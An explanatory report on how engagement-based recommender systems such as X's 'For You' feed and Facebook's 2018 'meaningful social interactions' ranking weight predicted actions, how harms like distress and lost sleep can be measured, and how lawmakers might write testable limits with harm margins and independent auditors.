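# Measuring harm from recommender systems and writing testable limits on engagement optimisation

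## How engagement ranking works and what counts as harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person to see. On social media the items are mostly posts and videos, and the ordered list is the feed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all depend on recommender systems, and a single platform may run several, such as one for the main feed and others for suggested accounts, notifications or adverts. Most of these systems rank items largely by predicted engagement. Engagement means what users do with recommended items, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or watching. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms funded by advertising earn more when people spend more time and do more on them, and that the extra activity also provides data for targeting adverts.

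Some of this activity goes along with low mood, regret or use that people struggle to control. Legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024, and the European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the recommender systems of the largest platforms since 2023. Legal limits on these systems are difficult to apply in practice because someone has to be able to tell whether a platform has broken them. That requires some knowledge of what the ranking formula does, and a measure of harm that captures what people assume it captures.

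### Ranking, step by step

X's ranking process is unusually easy to examine because the company published the working code of its "For You" feed, including the numbers it uses, on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026) reported the release in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for the Russian site SecurityLab. When a user opens the feed, X gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model predicts about sixty things for each post, including the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, block its author or report it. A formula combines these predictions into one score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, 50 posts go to final checks and 35 reach the screen. Other large platforms use much the same process.

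The formula that does the combining is the value model. In its simplest form it is a sum:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes weighted combinations like this as typical. Machine learning produces the probabilities, but people at the company choose the weights, so the weights are the natural place to look for what a platform is trying to get its users to do.

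In August X gave a like the weight 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Unwelcome reactions had negative weights: −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Suppose two posts compete for the top of someone's feed, both from accounts she follows. Post A is a landscape photograph, which she will quite probably like and probably not answer. Post B is a political insult, which she is less likely to like and more likely to answer. With invented probabilities, and with three of the actions only, the sums are:

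- Post A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001 = 0.107
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 − 43.2 × 0.002 = 0.134

The insult ranks above the photograph, even though she is five times as likely to like the photograph and twice as likely to reject the insult. We can then lower the reply weight from 5 to 3 and keep everything else the same.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of "not interested" | Score at reply weight 5 | Score at reply weight 3 |
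|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (photograph) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| Post B (insult) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | **0.134** | 0.054 |

The photograph now comes first. The order flips at a reply weight of about 4.1. Nothing about the user or the posts has changed.

X made a change of this kind in the summer of 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. X therefore raised the reply weight for posts by friends. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Bier describing a "15x" boost, but the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, which quadruples it, and does so only for original posts between people who follow each other. If the photographer in the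 example follows the user back, post A's score rises to 0.257, well above the insult's. Bier also said that the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he did not say how X counts ragebait, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

These weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, as a note that X's developers added to the code explains. Soon after the release, some people wrongly claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because they had divided 234 by 0.5. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would subtract a little less than half of what the like term adds.

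A second mistake, which matters more for anyone drafting a rule, is to read one weight on its own. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who follows the code releases, lists the weight on "not interested" as moving from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December 2026. Over the same months the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79. It grew relative to replies between friends, whose weight stayed at 20. A rule that fixed a number for one weight would miss these relative changes.

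It would also miss the adjustments made after the sum. X multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author. If the insult had come from a stranger, its score would have dropped from 0.134 to 0.100, just below the photograph's. Some platforms may also have no list of weights to publish. Moehring and colleagues describe systems in which staff assign values to past behaviour, and a neural network trained on those values produces the score directly.

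### What the system can learn about a user

The predictions use two kinds of data. The system infers implicit signals from behaviour, such as watch time or scrolling speed. Users give the system explicit signals deliberately, such as by answering a survey or tapping "show me less". Likes and replies fall between the two, because they are deliberate but addressed to another person, and the user may not intend to instruct the feed.

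Platforms have far more implicit data than survey responses, because people produce it by using the app, while only a small fraction ever see a survey. But behaviour can be a poor guide to what someone wants. Moehring and colleagues borrow an analogy in which a party guest empties a bowl of crisps despite intending to eat better, and the host sees the empty bowl and refills it.

When Twitter (now X) published an earlier version of its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* described as welcome the apparent absence of any prediction of how long users would pause on a post while scrolling. The worry was that a system optimising for pauses would spread things people cannot help staring at. The 2026 code does include a term for viewing time, weighted at 0.004 per predicted second. A prediction of thirty seconds would therefore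 add 0.12, more than the whole score of the photograph above, although the way the model scales its predictions may make the real contribution quite different.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes an earlier, more principled approach, a model run on millions of Twitter users. Its anchor was one explicit signal, a click on "See less often", which was taken to mean that the user did not value the tweet. The model then estimated how strongly each other behaviour indicated value. Retweets were the best evidence, replies weaker and clicks weaker still. X's 2026 weights reverse the order of the first two, with 5 for a reply and 1 for a repost, though the two orderings are not strictly comparable because X's weights also compensate for how rare an action is. There is other evidence for being suspicious of replies. Ziv Epstein of Stanford and his co-authors recorded the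 feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and asked them about their values. 404 Media reports that replies, which made up 6.8% of interactions, were where users' behaviour departed from their stated values, as they replied to posts that conflicted with those values. The study was observational, so it cannot by itself establish that the reply weight caused the mismatch it found between users' values and the posts that X amplified.

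One reason not to rank on explicit signals alone is noise. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) bases the choice of a weight on how faithfully a behaviour reflects value to the user, how hard it is for the people who make posts to manipulate, and how accurately the system can predict it. A rare action such as a survey answer may reflect value very faithfully but be hard to predict. Platforms address this by training models to predict how a user would have answered. These predictions are useful, but Stray and colleagues warn that they are themselves proxies and can diverge from the real answers.

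### Ways of measuring harm

Ekstrand, Beattie and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Algorithms*, insist that one should define an impact before measuring it. This is easy to get wrong with feeds because "harm" covers different things. Moehring and colleagues separate harmful content, such as encouragement to self-harm, from harmful use of the product, such as compulsive scrolling or lost sleep. If a teenager stays up until three watching cookery videos, inspecting the videos would not reveal the problem. Moehring and colleagues also count unwanted contact and the misuse of personal information as harms.

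Questionnaires on distress and wellbeing come closest to measuring what lawmakers say they care about. Distress means negative emotional states such as anxiety, low mood or loneliness, and wellbeing means how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives. The nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, a common measure of low mood, adds up answers about how often a person has had symptoms of depression in the past two weeks to give a score from 0 to 27. On a typical wellbeing item, people rate how much they agree with the statement "The conditions of my life are excellent." These scores reflect everything in a person's life, including exams and family quarrels, so it is hard to isolate the influence of a feed. They also amount to health data, so collecting them raises privacy concerns.

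Scales of problematic use measure use that a person feels unable to control and that interferes with sleep, work or relationships. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for example, has six questions, including whether the person has tried to cut down and failed. Researchers can use it to distinguish heavy users who are content from those who are not, which they can't do by counting hours. But some of its questions are about restlessness or using social media to forget personal problems, so people in distress will tend to score higher regardless of how the feed affects them.

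Another measure is users' ratings of regret and satisfaction. Facebook has asked users whether individual posts were "worth their time", and YouTube asks for ratings of past recommendations. These ratings are quick and apply to a particular item or session, so they can be used in ranking. They miss harm that users do not notice, or that builds up over months from items that each seemed fine.

In a bad-experience survey, respondents say whether they had a specific experience on a platform within a set period, such as receiving an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. The share who say yes is the bad-experience rate. It includes contact and content that nobody reported to the platform. However, it depends on respondents' memories and on what each of them considers, for example, bullying, and it doesn't show whether the recommender system contributed to the event.

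Exposure counts measure the feed rather than the user, for example by counting how many posts about self-harm the system showed to users under 18 last month. This links the count directly to the recommender, but it doesn't show the effect on the person. The count also relies on labels, and some harm doesn't correspond to any label. Ekstrand and colleagues mention baby products, which a system may keep recommending to someone who has lost a pregnancy.

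Finally, behavioural proxies use patterns in usage logs as indirect measures of harm. Late-night use is a popular candidate because adolescents often report being on social media late and losing track of time, and short sleep is associated with learning problems and depression. The logs cover every user without a survey, but they require a record of when each person was awake and online. They also don't show why someone was online. The same late-night entry could come from a nurse coming off a shift at two in the morning, a fourteen-year-old who cannot stop using the app, or a person who opened it because she already could not sleep.

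### Whether a measure means what it seems to

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Stray and colleagues set out several ways to examine it. Late-night use, as a measure of lost sleep, has face validity because it is plausible on its surface. Content validity means covering all the relevant parts of the concept. Late-night use does less well here, since someone may put the phone down at eleven and lie awake over what she saw. Convergent validity is agreement with other accepted measures, and comparing the logs with sleep diaries would test this. Discriminant validity means that the measure picks up something other measures do not. If late-night minutes merely rise and fall with total minutes, they only measure heavy use. A measure must also be reliable, meaning that repeating it under the same conditions gives roughly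 the same result.

A measure can become less valid once decisions depend on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests, where teachers start to teach to the test once results decide who moves up, and the same mark no longer means the same thing. A platform with a cap on use after midnight could move its most absorbing videos to half past ten, which would reduce recorded use after midnight but might not improve sleep.

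### How big, and caused by what

Questionnaires use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread. If one group averages 6.5 points on a distress questionnaire, another averages 6.0, and the SD is 5, the standardised effect is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The SD depends on who is in the sample, so the same half-point difference would give an effect of 0.125 in a more uniform population with an SD of 4.

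Effects in this field tend to look tiny. One study cited by Stray and colleagues, by Shakya and Christakis, followed people over time and linked social media use to a fall of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation in self-reported mental health. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would move the average person from the 50th to about the 53rd percentile of distress, which she would hardly notice. But if scores follow a bell curve and 10% of users are above the cut-off at which a doctor would want to follow up, shifting everyone by that amount towards more distress would raise the share to about 11.5%. On a platform with 100 million users, that is about 1.5 million more people. Psychologists usually call an effect of around 0.2 "small", but that convention does not determine how much harm a law should tolerate.

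All of that assumes that the feed causes the shift, which a correlation across users does not show. When the 2026 World Happiness Report appeared, Deutsche Welle's *Social media makes people unhappy* (2026) claimed causation in its headline, but its text said that heavy use, especially above seven hours a day, is linked to lower wellbeing among young people. Such a link can arise even if the feed has no effect on anyone. For example, a group of 1,000 teenagers might include 200 who are lonely. Half of the lonely ones are in distress, compared with a tenth of the rest. Lonely teenagers also scroll more, so 100 of the 200 are heavy users, compared with 100 of the other 800. Among the 200 heavy users, 60 are then in distress (50 lonely, 10 not), or 30%. Among the 800 light users, 120 are, or 15%. Heavy users are twice as likely to be in distress, yet taking the feed away would help none of them.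 Causation can also run the other way, if people who already feel low turn to their phones.

A legislator who wants to restrict engagement optimisation needs evidence about its effects in particular, as well as those of social media as a whole. In their chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that the harms to individual users are so many and so varied that social media must be harming whole populations, and that its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among adolescents. Even if they are right, some of that harm may come from other parts of a platform, such as messages, follower counts and posts from friends. Stray and colleagues note that most studies of wellbeing cannot separate the effects of algorithmic content selection from those of the rest of the platform, and that broadcast television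 can be habit-forming without any personalisation.

The clearest way to measure how a ranking affects users is to assign them at random to different rankings and compare the groups. Loneliness, age and family trouble are then distributed about equally across the groups, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the ranking. Platforms run these tests constantly, and the proposal for year-long holdout experiments builds on them.

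### The parts of a testable constraint

A constraint is testable if someone can show that a platform has broken it. It must specify a system, a measure, a comparison, a threshold and a tester. A ban on "addictive algorithms" specifies none of these properly, and a ban on engagement that correlates with distress fails for the reason just given. A testable rule could prohibit the default video feed from raising the average score of users aged 13 to 17 on a specified distress questionnaire by more than 0.05 SD over six months, relative to randomly chosen users of the same age whose feed does not use predicted watch time. An independent auditor would determine whether the platform had complied.

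The rule is specific enough that people can dispute any of its numbers and know what they are disputing. The system is the default video feed, excluding search and messages. The measure is the questionnaire, and its usefulness depends on how valid it is for this age group. The comparison is with a particular alternative feed, because "more distress" has no meaning without a baseline. The threshold of 0.05 SD is the harm margin, the largest increase in measured harm that the rule allows. The margin cannot sensibly be zero, because two random groups always differ a little by chance. How far above zero to set it is a political decision, though statistics can inform it.

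The engineers would find all of this familiar. Stray and colleagues describe how product teams set numerical "guardrails", which limit how far a new feature may push down a metric that the company wants to protect. Ekstrand and colleagues list a maximum loss of engagement among their examples. A legal constraint would work the same way, but would limit distress or lost sleep instead. The difference is in the fifth part. Inside a company, the people who set the guardrail also hold the data, run the test and decide what to do about a bad result. If the same people test compliance with a law, the company could break it and no one outside could show that it had, even if the breach appeared in the company's own figures.

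## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its later harm surveys

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked its main feed, then called the News Feed, with the stated aim of improving users' wellbeing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, changed product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. Staff called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know an unusual amount about what followed because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed many internal documents in 2021.

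Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained the change publicly in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those higher, while publishers' posts and videos would rank lower. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and presented this as a worthwhile sacrifice.

Falling activity was another motive for the change. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from the leaked memos that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and that staff feared people would eventually leave. An employee in a training video linked this fear to wellbeing: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." That may well be true over several years, but combining the two motives meant that Facebook used one number both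 as a proxy for wellbeing and as a way to reverse the decline in activity.

### The research behind the target

*Hard Questions*, published a month before the change, set out Facebook researchers' view of the evidence (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). It distinguished passive use, such as scrolling, from active use, such as messaging and commenting. In one experiment, students told to read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students told to post or talk to friends. In another study, people who clicked about four times as many links as average, or liked twice as many posts, reported worse mental health. The finding about likes is a reason to question a ranking target that awards points for them.

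Much of the favourable evidence came from Moira Burke herself, working with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Carnegie Mellon, one of their studies surveyed Facebook users monthly for three months and matched the answers with de-identified counts of each person's activity in the previous month. Collins's *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook* quotes the finding that wellbeing improved with "targeted, composed communication from strong ties", but not with one-click feedback or with reading what friends broadcast to everyone. Because the study followed the same people over time, the result is less likely to mean only that happier people use Facebook more. But nobody assigned the messages at random, so a new relationship, for example, could have led to both the messages and the better mood. Facebook's *Online or offline, connecting with close friends improves well-being*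 (2016), a summary of related work by the same two researchers, called the effects "all pretty small".

Later research has given little support to the distinction between active and passive use. *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*, a meta-analysis of 141 studies with about 145,000 participants, found that most of the correlations were below 0.10 in size, so the type of use accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the outcome. In a 2022 review, Valkenburg found that most studies did not support the hypothesis. She suggested that time spent on active or passive use is too coarse a measure because it ignores what the posts contain and who sends them, and Facebook's formula was coarse in the same way.

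### How the points worked

Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how staff chose the weights in a little over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the form of the interaction. Staff also used experiments in which some people's posts got extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts each kind of feedback would lead those people to write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which is different from what made them feel better.

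Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were. For the first half of 2018 the scale looked like this, assuming that interactions between friends counted in full:

| Interaction | Between friends | Between members of a group (× 0.5) | Between strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
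| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different words. Both "So sorry for your loss" and "you are a complete idiot" therefore earned 30 points from a friend. The multiplier for strangers, which reduced this to 9 points, was meant to favour friendship, but it was too weak to offset the weight on comments. For example, a friend's holiday photograph with 40 likes and three significant comments from friends scores 40 + 90 = 130, while a news link with 20 significant comments between strangers scores 20 × 9 = 180.

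Facebook used this scale to judge whether the feed was succeeding, and tuned the ranking to raise the total. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the company had already been ranking on likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested the scale at three strengths before launch.

### What happened to angry and divisive posts

By the company's own measures, the change worked. According to Hagey and Horwitz, time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to a 2019 internal note cited by Metz, MSI increased the time people spent looking at the News Feed. Both can be true if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

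That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in writing that his most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since his traffic had fallen by 13%. But a Facebook researcher checked in November and found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. Other staff found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

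In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the ranking change had led it to shift its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

This evidence is suggestive but mixed in quality. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and it is easier for a party to blame an algorithm than to admit that it chose its strategy. Constella Intelligence, a risk consultancy, counted a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but a constitutional crisis could have produced that rise under any ranking. Facebook's usual experiments, which compare users on the new ranking with users on the old one, could not easily have settled the question either, because a political party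 writes the same posts for everybody. If it makes its posts nastier to suit the new ranking, users on the old ranking see them too, so the comparison misses the change.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed this account. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the Wall Street Journal of cherry-picking quotations from the leaked material, and a spokesman, Andy Stone, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. Clegg's complaint has some merit, because outsiders have only the documents that Haugen took, and not all of those are public. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published two batches for Gizmodo in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but left out two parts of the main series of notes on MSI as too sensitive. A worried memo shows that an employee was worried, and there may be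 other memos that disagree. But missing context would not change the weights themselves, such as the one of 30 points. Meta could also respond to the complaint about selective evidence by publishing the rest of the documents.

### Goodhart's law in the feed

Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its validity once decisions depend on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Facebook's measure was the number of comments, which tend to go along with friendship, and it failed for more than one reason.

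Part of the problem is that a feed shows only the highest-ranked posts. For example, a network might have 1,000 posts with comments. On 950 of them, friends are chatting, with about five comments per post. On the other 50, strangers are quarrelling, with about sixty per post. A researcher who samples these posts at random will correctly conclude that 95% of posts with comments are friendly. But a feed that shows the 35 posts with the most comments will consist entirely of quarrels, even though nobody has cheated or changed their behaviour.

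Publishers and political parties then learn which posts the feed favours and make more of them. The next year, 200 in every thousand posts may be quarrels, so the researcher's sample looks worse too. Users can influence the feed with less effort. Until late 2020, a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, so people typed full stops under posts they wanted to spread.

The proxy also had a weakness before anyone optimised it. A message from a close friend may lift someone's mood because the friend made the effort to write. If Facebook raises the number of comments by showing people posts they cannot resist answering, the extra comments don't reflect that effort, and there was never much reason to expect them to improve wellbeing.

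Zuckerberg described a related pattern in a 2018 company note, which Moehring and colleagues quote. Wherever Facebook drew the line for prohibited content, he wrote, people engaged more with posts that came closer to it, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This held for almost every category of content. Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues reply that it partly results from the platform's design, because the ranking rewards people for making such posts. The cause matters for drafting a rule. If people behave this way regardless of the ranking, a stricter ban only moves the pattern to the new line, but if the ranking produces it, a different ranking should weaken it, which a platform could test.

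### Changing the weights

Facebook kept revising the formula for the next three years. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) traces changes to the weight of the "angry" reaction. Since 2017 Facebook had counted every reaction emoji as five likes. It cut this to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020 it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists had confirmed in 2019 that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material, but proposals to act on this failed twice that year.

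When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. So a platform can sometimes reduce harmful content without reducing activity. The angry reaction was a small input to the ranking, however. Users clicked it 429 million times a week, against 63 billion likes, so even at five points each it contributed only about 3% as much as likes did.

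Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, which was enough to move an average post, with a score of a few hundred, far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. A platform could therefore obey a law requiring it to halve the scores of harmful posts and still leave those with the highest scores where they were.

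One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Facebook removed this part for political and health posts in the spring of 2020, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She reported that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though Facebook had adopted MSI to protect its users' wellbeing.

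In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content. Social Media Today, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports two side effects of reducing political content: views of high-quality news publishers fell by more than views of less trusted ones, and complaints about misinformation rose. A count of political posts alone would have shown the intended reduction but neither side effect.

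### The "bad for the world" test

By 2020 Facebook was also asking users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe this as part of a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Its engineers trained a model on the answers to predict how users would rate other posts, and used the predictions to move the worst ones down the feed.

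In the first test, users saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. The company calls each visit a session, and executives watch the number closely. The team wrote in its summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." It then tried a milder version, which demoted more posts but demoted each one less. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable content in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

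Few cases show the conflict between reducing harm and serving a platform's objective as clearly, because the same team measured both and recorded the reasons for its choice. Roose and colleagues don't report how much exposure or sessions fell, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a large reduction in harm to keep a few visits, or a small reduction to keep many. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told them that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

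The loss of visits may also not have been permanent. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray, a researcher on recommender systems, and Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years. They described a 2019 experiment in which Facebook removed its quality signals, such as predictions of clickbait, from some users' feeds. Those users eventually used the platform less. Iyer said that the benefit of keeping the signals took about two years to appear, and that in the short run they looked like a drawback. A team that judges changes by one month's sessions would therefore reject some that are beneficial in the long run.

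"Bad for the world" is a limited measure of harm. It records an opinion about society, and people may give that answer about any post from the other political side. It does not measure the respondent's own distress or sleep, whereas the later surveys covered teenagers' own experiences on Instagram. It does intrude less on privacy, because users rate posts without revealing anything about their health, although the model then estimates the opinions of everyone who never answered.

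A rule could use such a measure, but it would have to state a quantity to distinguish the two versions of the demotion. Both would satisfy a law that required platforms to "reduce exposure to content that users consider harmful". The law could instead require, for example, that users see at least 20% fewer posts rated "bad for the world" than a randomly selected group whose feed lacks the demotion. Facebook in effect held sessions fixed and accepted the reduction in harm that this allowed, whereas a harm margin would require a set reduction even if sessions fell.

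### Survey signals since then

Meta has since put more survey answers into its ranking. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) announced that Facebook would favour links that survey responses suggested people were likely to find "worth their time". Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) presented surveys as the way to measure long-term value, which guided how the system combined its other predictions. Adweek's *Facebook Seeks More User Input for Its News Feed Ranking Process* reported new survey questions, including whether a post was inspirational.

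The most detailed account is Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which concerns short videos. Engineers asked randomly chosen users one question, how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. They trained a small model on the answers, using the main system's existing predictions as inputs, and fed its output into the final value model. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the earlier rules of thumb and 63.2% of those identified by the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The conflict of 2020 does not appear here, but the survey asked about interest, and people can be deeply interested in videos that harm them, for example by keeping them awake.

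*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compares three survey questions by how well the answers help predict whether a user will return the next day. Without any survey answers, the researchers' model was right 78% of the time. Adding "Was this video worth your time?" left accuracy at 78%, and a question about interests raised it to 78.2%. Asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like this one raised it to 83%, so the researchers built their ranking signal on that question. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of content fell by 1.36%. The researchers acknowledge that so short a test cannot establish longer-term value to users.

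The question is an explicit signal, but it still measures retention. Someone who cannot stop using the app could truthfully answer "very likely". If a law required platforms to rank on explicit signals in the hope of reducing their reliance on engagement, it would permit this question, and the platform would have good commercial reasons to choose it. Pinterest instead surveys users about "inspiration" and "relevance" and uses the answers to vet new models before launch, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*. The same commentary finds survey signals "far from pervasive" across platforms, because good questions take work, answers are noisy and frequent interruptions annoy people.

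It is hard to tell from outside Meta how much the surveys count. Meta publishes a list of the predictions behind the Facebook feed, grouped into three tiers by how much it tends to use them, and "worth your time" appears to be in the second. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* lists ten significant predictions for short videos, the first of which is how long the user is likely to watch. It was updated in June 2026, five months after the engineers described their survey model, but none of the ten predictions mentions a survey, and Meta gives no weights for them.

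## Experiments comparing engagement feeds with alternatives

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking comes from the company itself or from leaked files. Researchers have since found ways to study ranking without a platform's help. They compare the posts a platform shows someone with a different selection for the same person, or they reorder the person's feed in their browser. Messages, follower counts and notifications stay the same, so a difference in mood or behaviour points to the ranking. Experiments that pay people to leave a platform cannot isolate the effect of ranking, because they take away friends and messages along with the feed.

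### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets from each user's personalised feed and hid them during collection. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, which is what Twitter's chronological feed would have shown. Users then rated all of these tweets, with the two feeds mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported how the tweet made them feel about their own side and the other side.

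The chronological feed is a useful baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will have a fairly angry feed under any ranking, and earlier studies that linked emotional posts to high engagement could not separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the algorithm.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed, in SD | All tweets | Political tweets |
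|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Tweets in the engagement feed were also 0.24 SD more hostile to political opponents and left readers feeling 0.17 SD worse about those opponents. Readers felt more of every emotion on the list, including happiness, although the researchers had predicted that the engagement feed would leave them happier and less angry, since Twitter tests whether its rankings bring users back. These standard deviations describe how ratings vary in the chronological feed, so a 0.27 SD rise in anger at tweets is not comparable to a 0.27 SD rise on a distress questionnaire, which would be very large.

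The last row of the table casts doubt on engagement as evidence of what people want. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes a control group of nearly two million daily accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. According to figures cited in *Bonsai* (El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), the group was seeing about 38% fewer posts a day by November 2021. When Meta tested partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Engagement ranking clearly holds people's attention, but Twitter's users wanted the political posts it selected less than they wanted their contacts' most recent posts.

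Milli and her co-authors then built a third feed from the same tweets, using the ten that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed and left readers happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on stated preferences can therefore be both more pleasant and more one-sided. Most of this problem disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile ones.

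The audit covers one moment in each user's feed, and people don't normally rate twenty tweets in a row when they use Twitter. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. The audit probably understates the ranking algorithm's effects. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over the years its choices also affect the chronological feed that served as the baseline.

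### How a longer session can be worth less

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, offer a mathematical account of how people can spend more time on something they value less. It is also where the party guest and the bowl of crisps come from. Their user has two selves. The deliberate self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave once it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item grips it, the next one follows before the deliberate self gets a say. The model needs four quantities:

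- v is the average value of an item to the deliberate self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, which the researchers call "moreishness".

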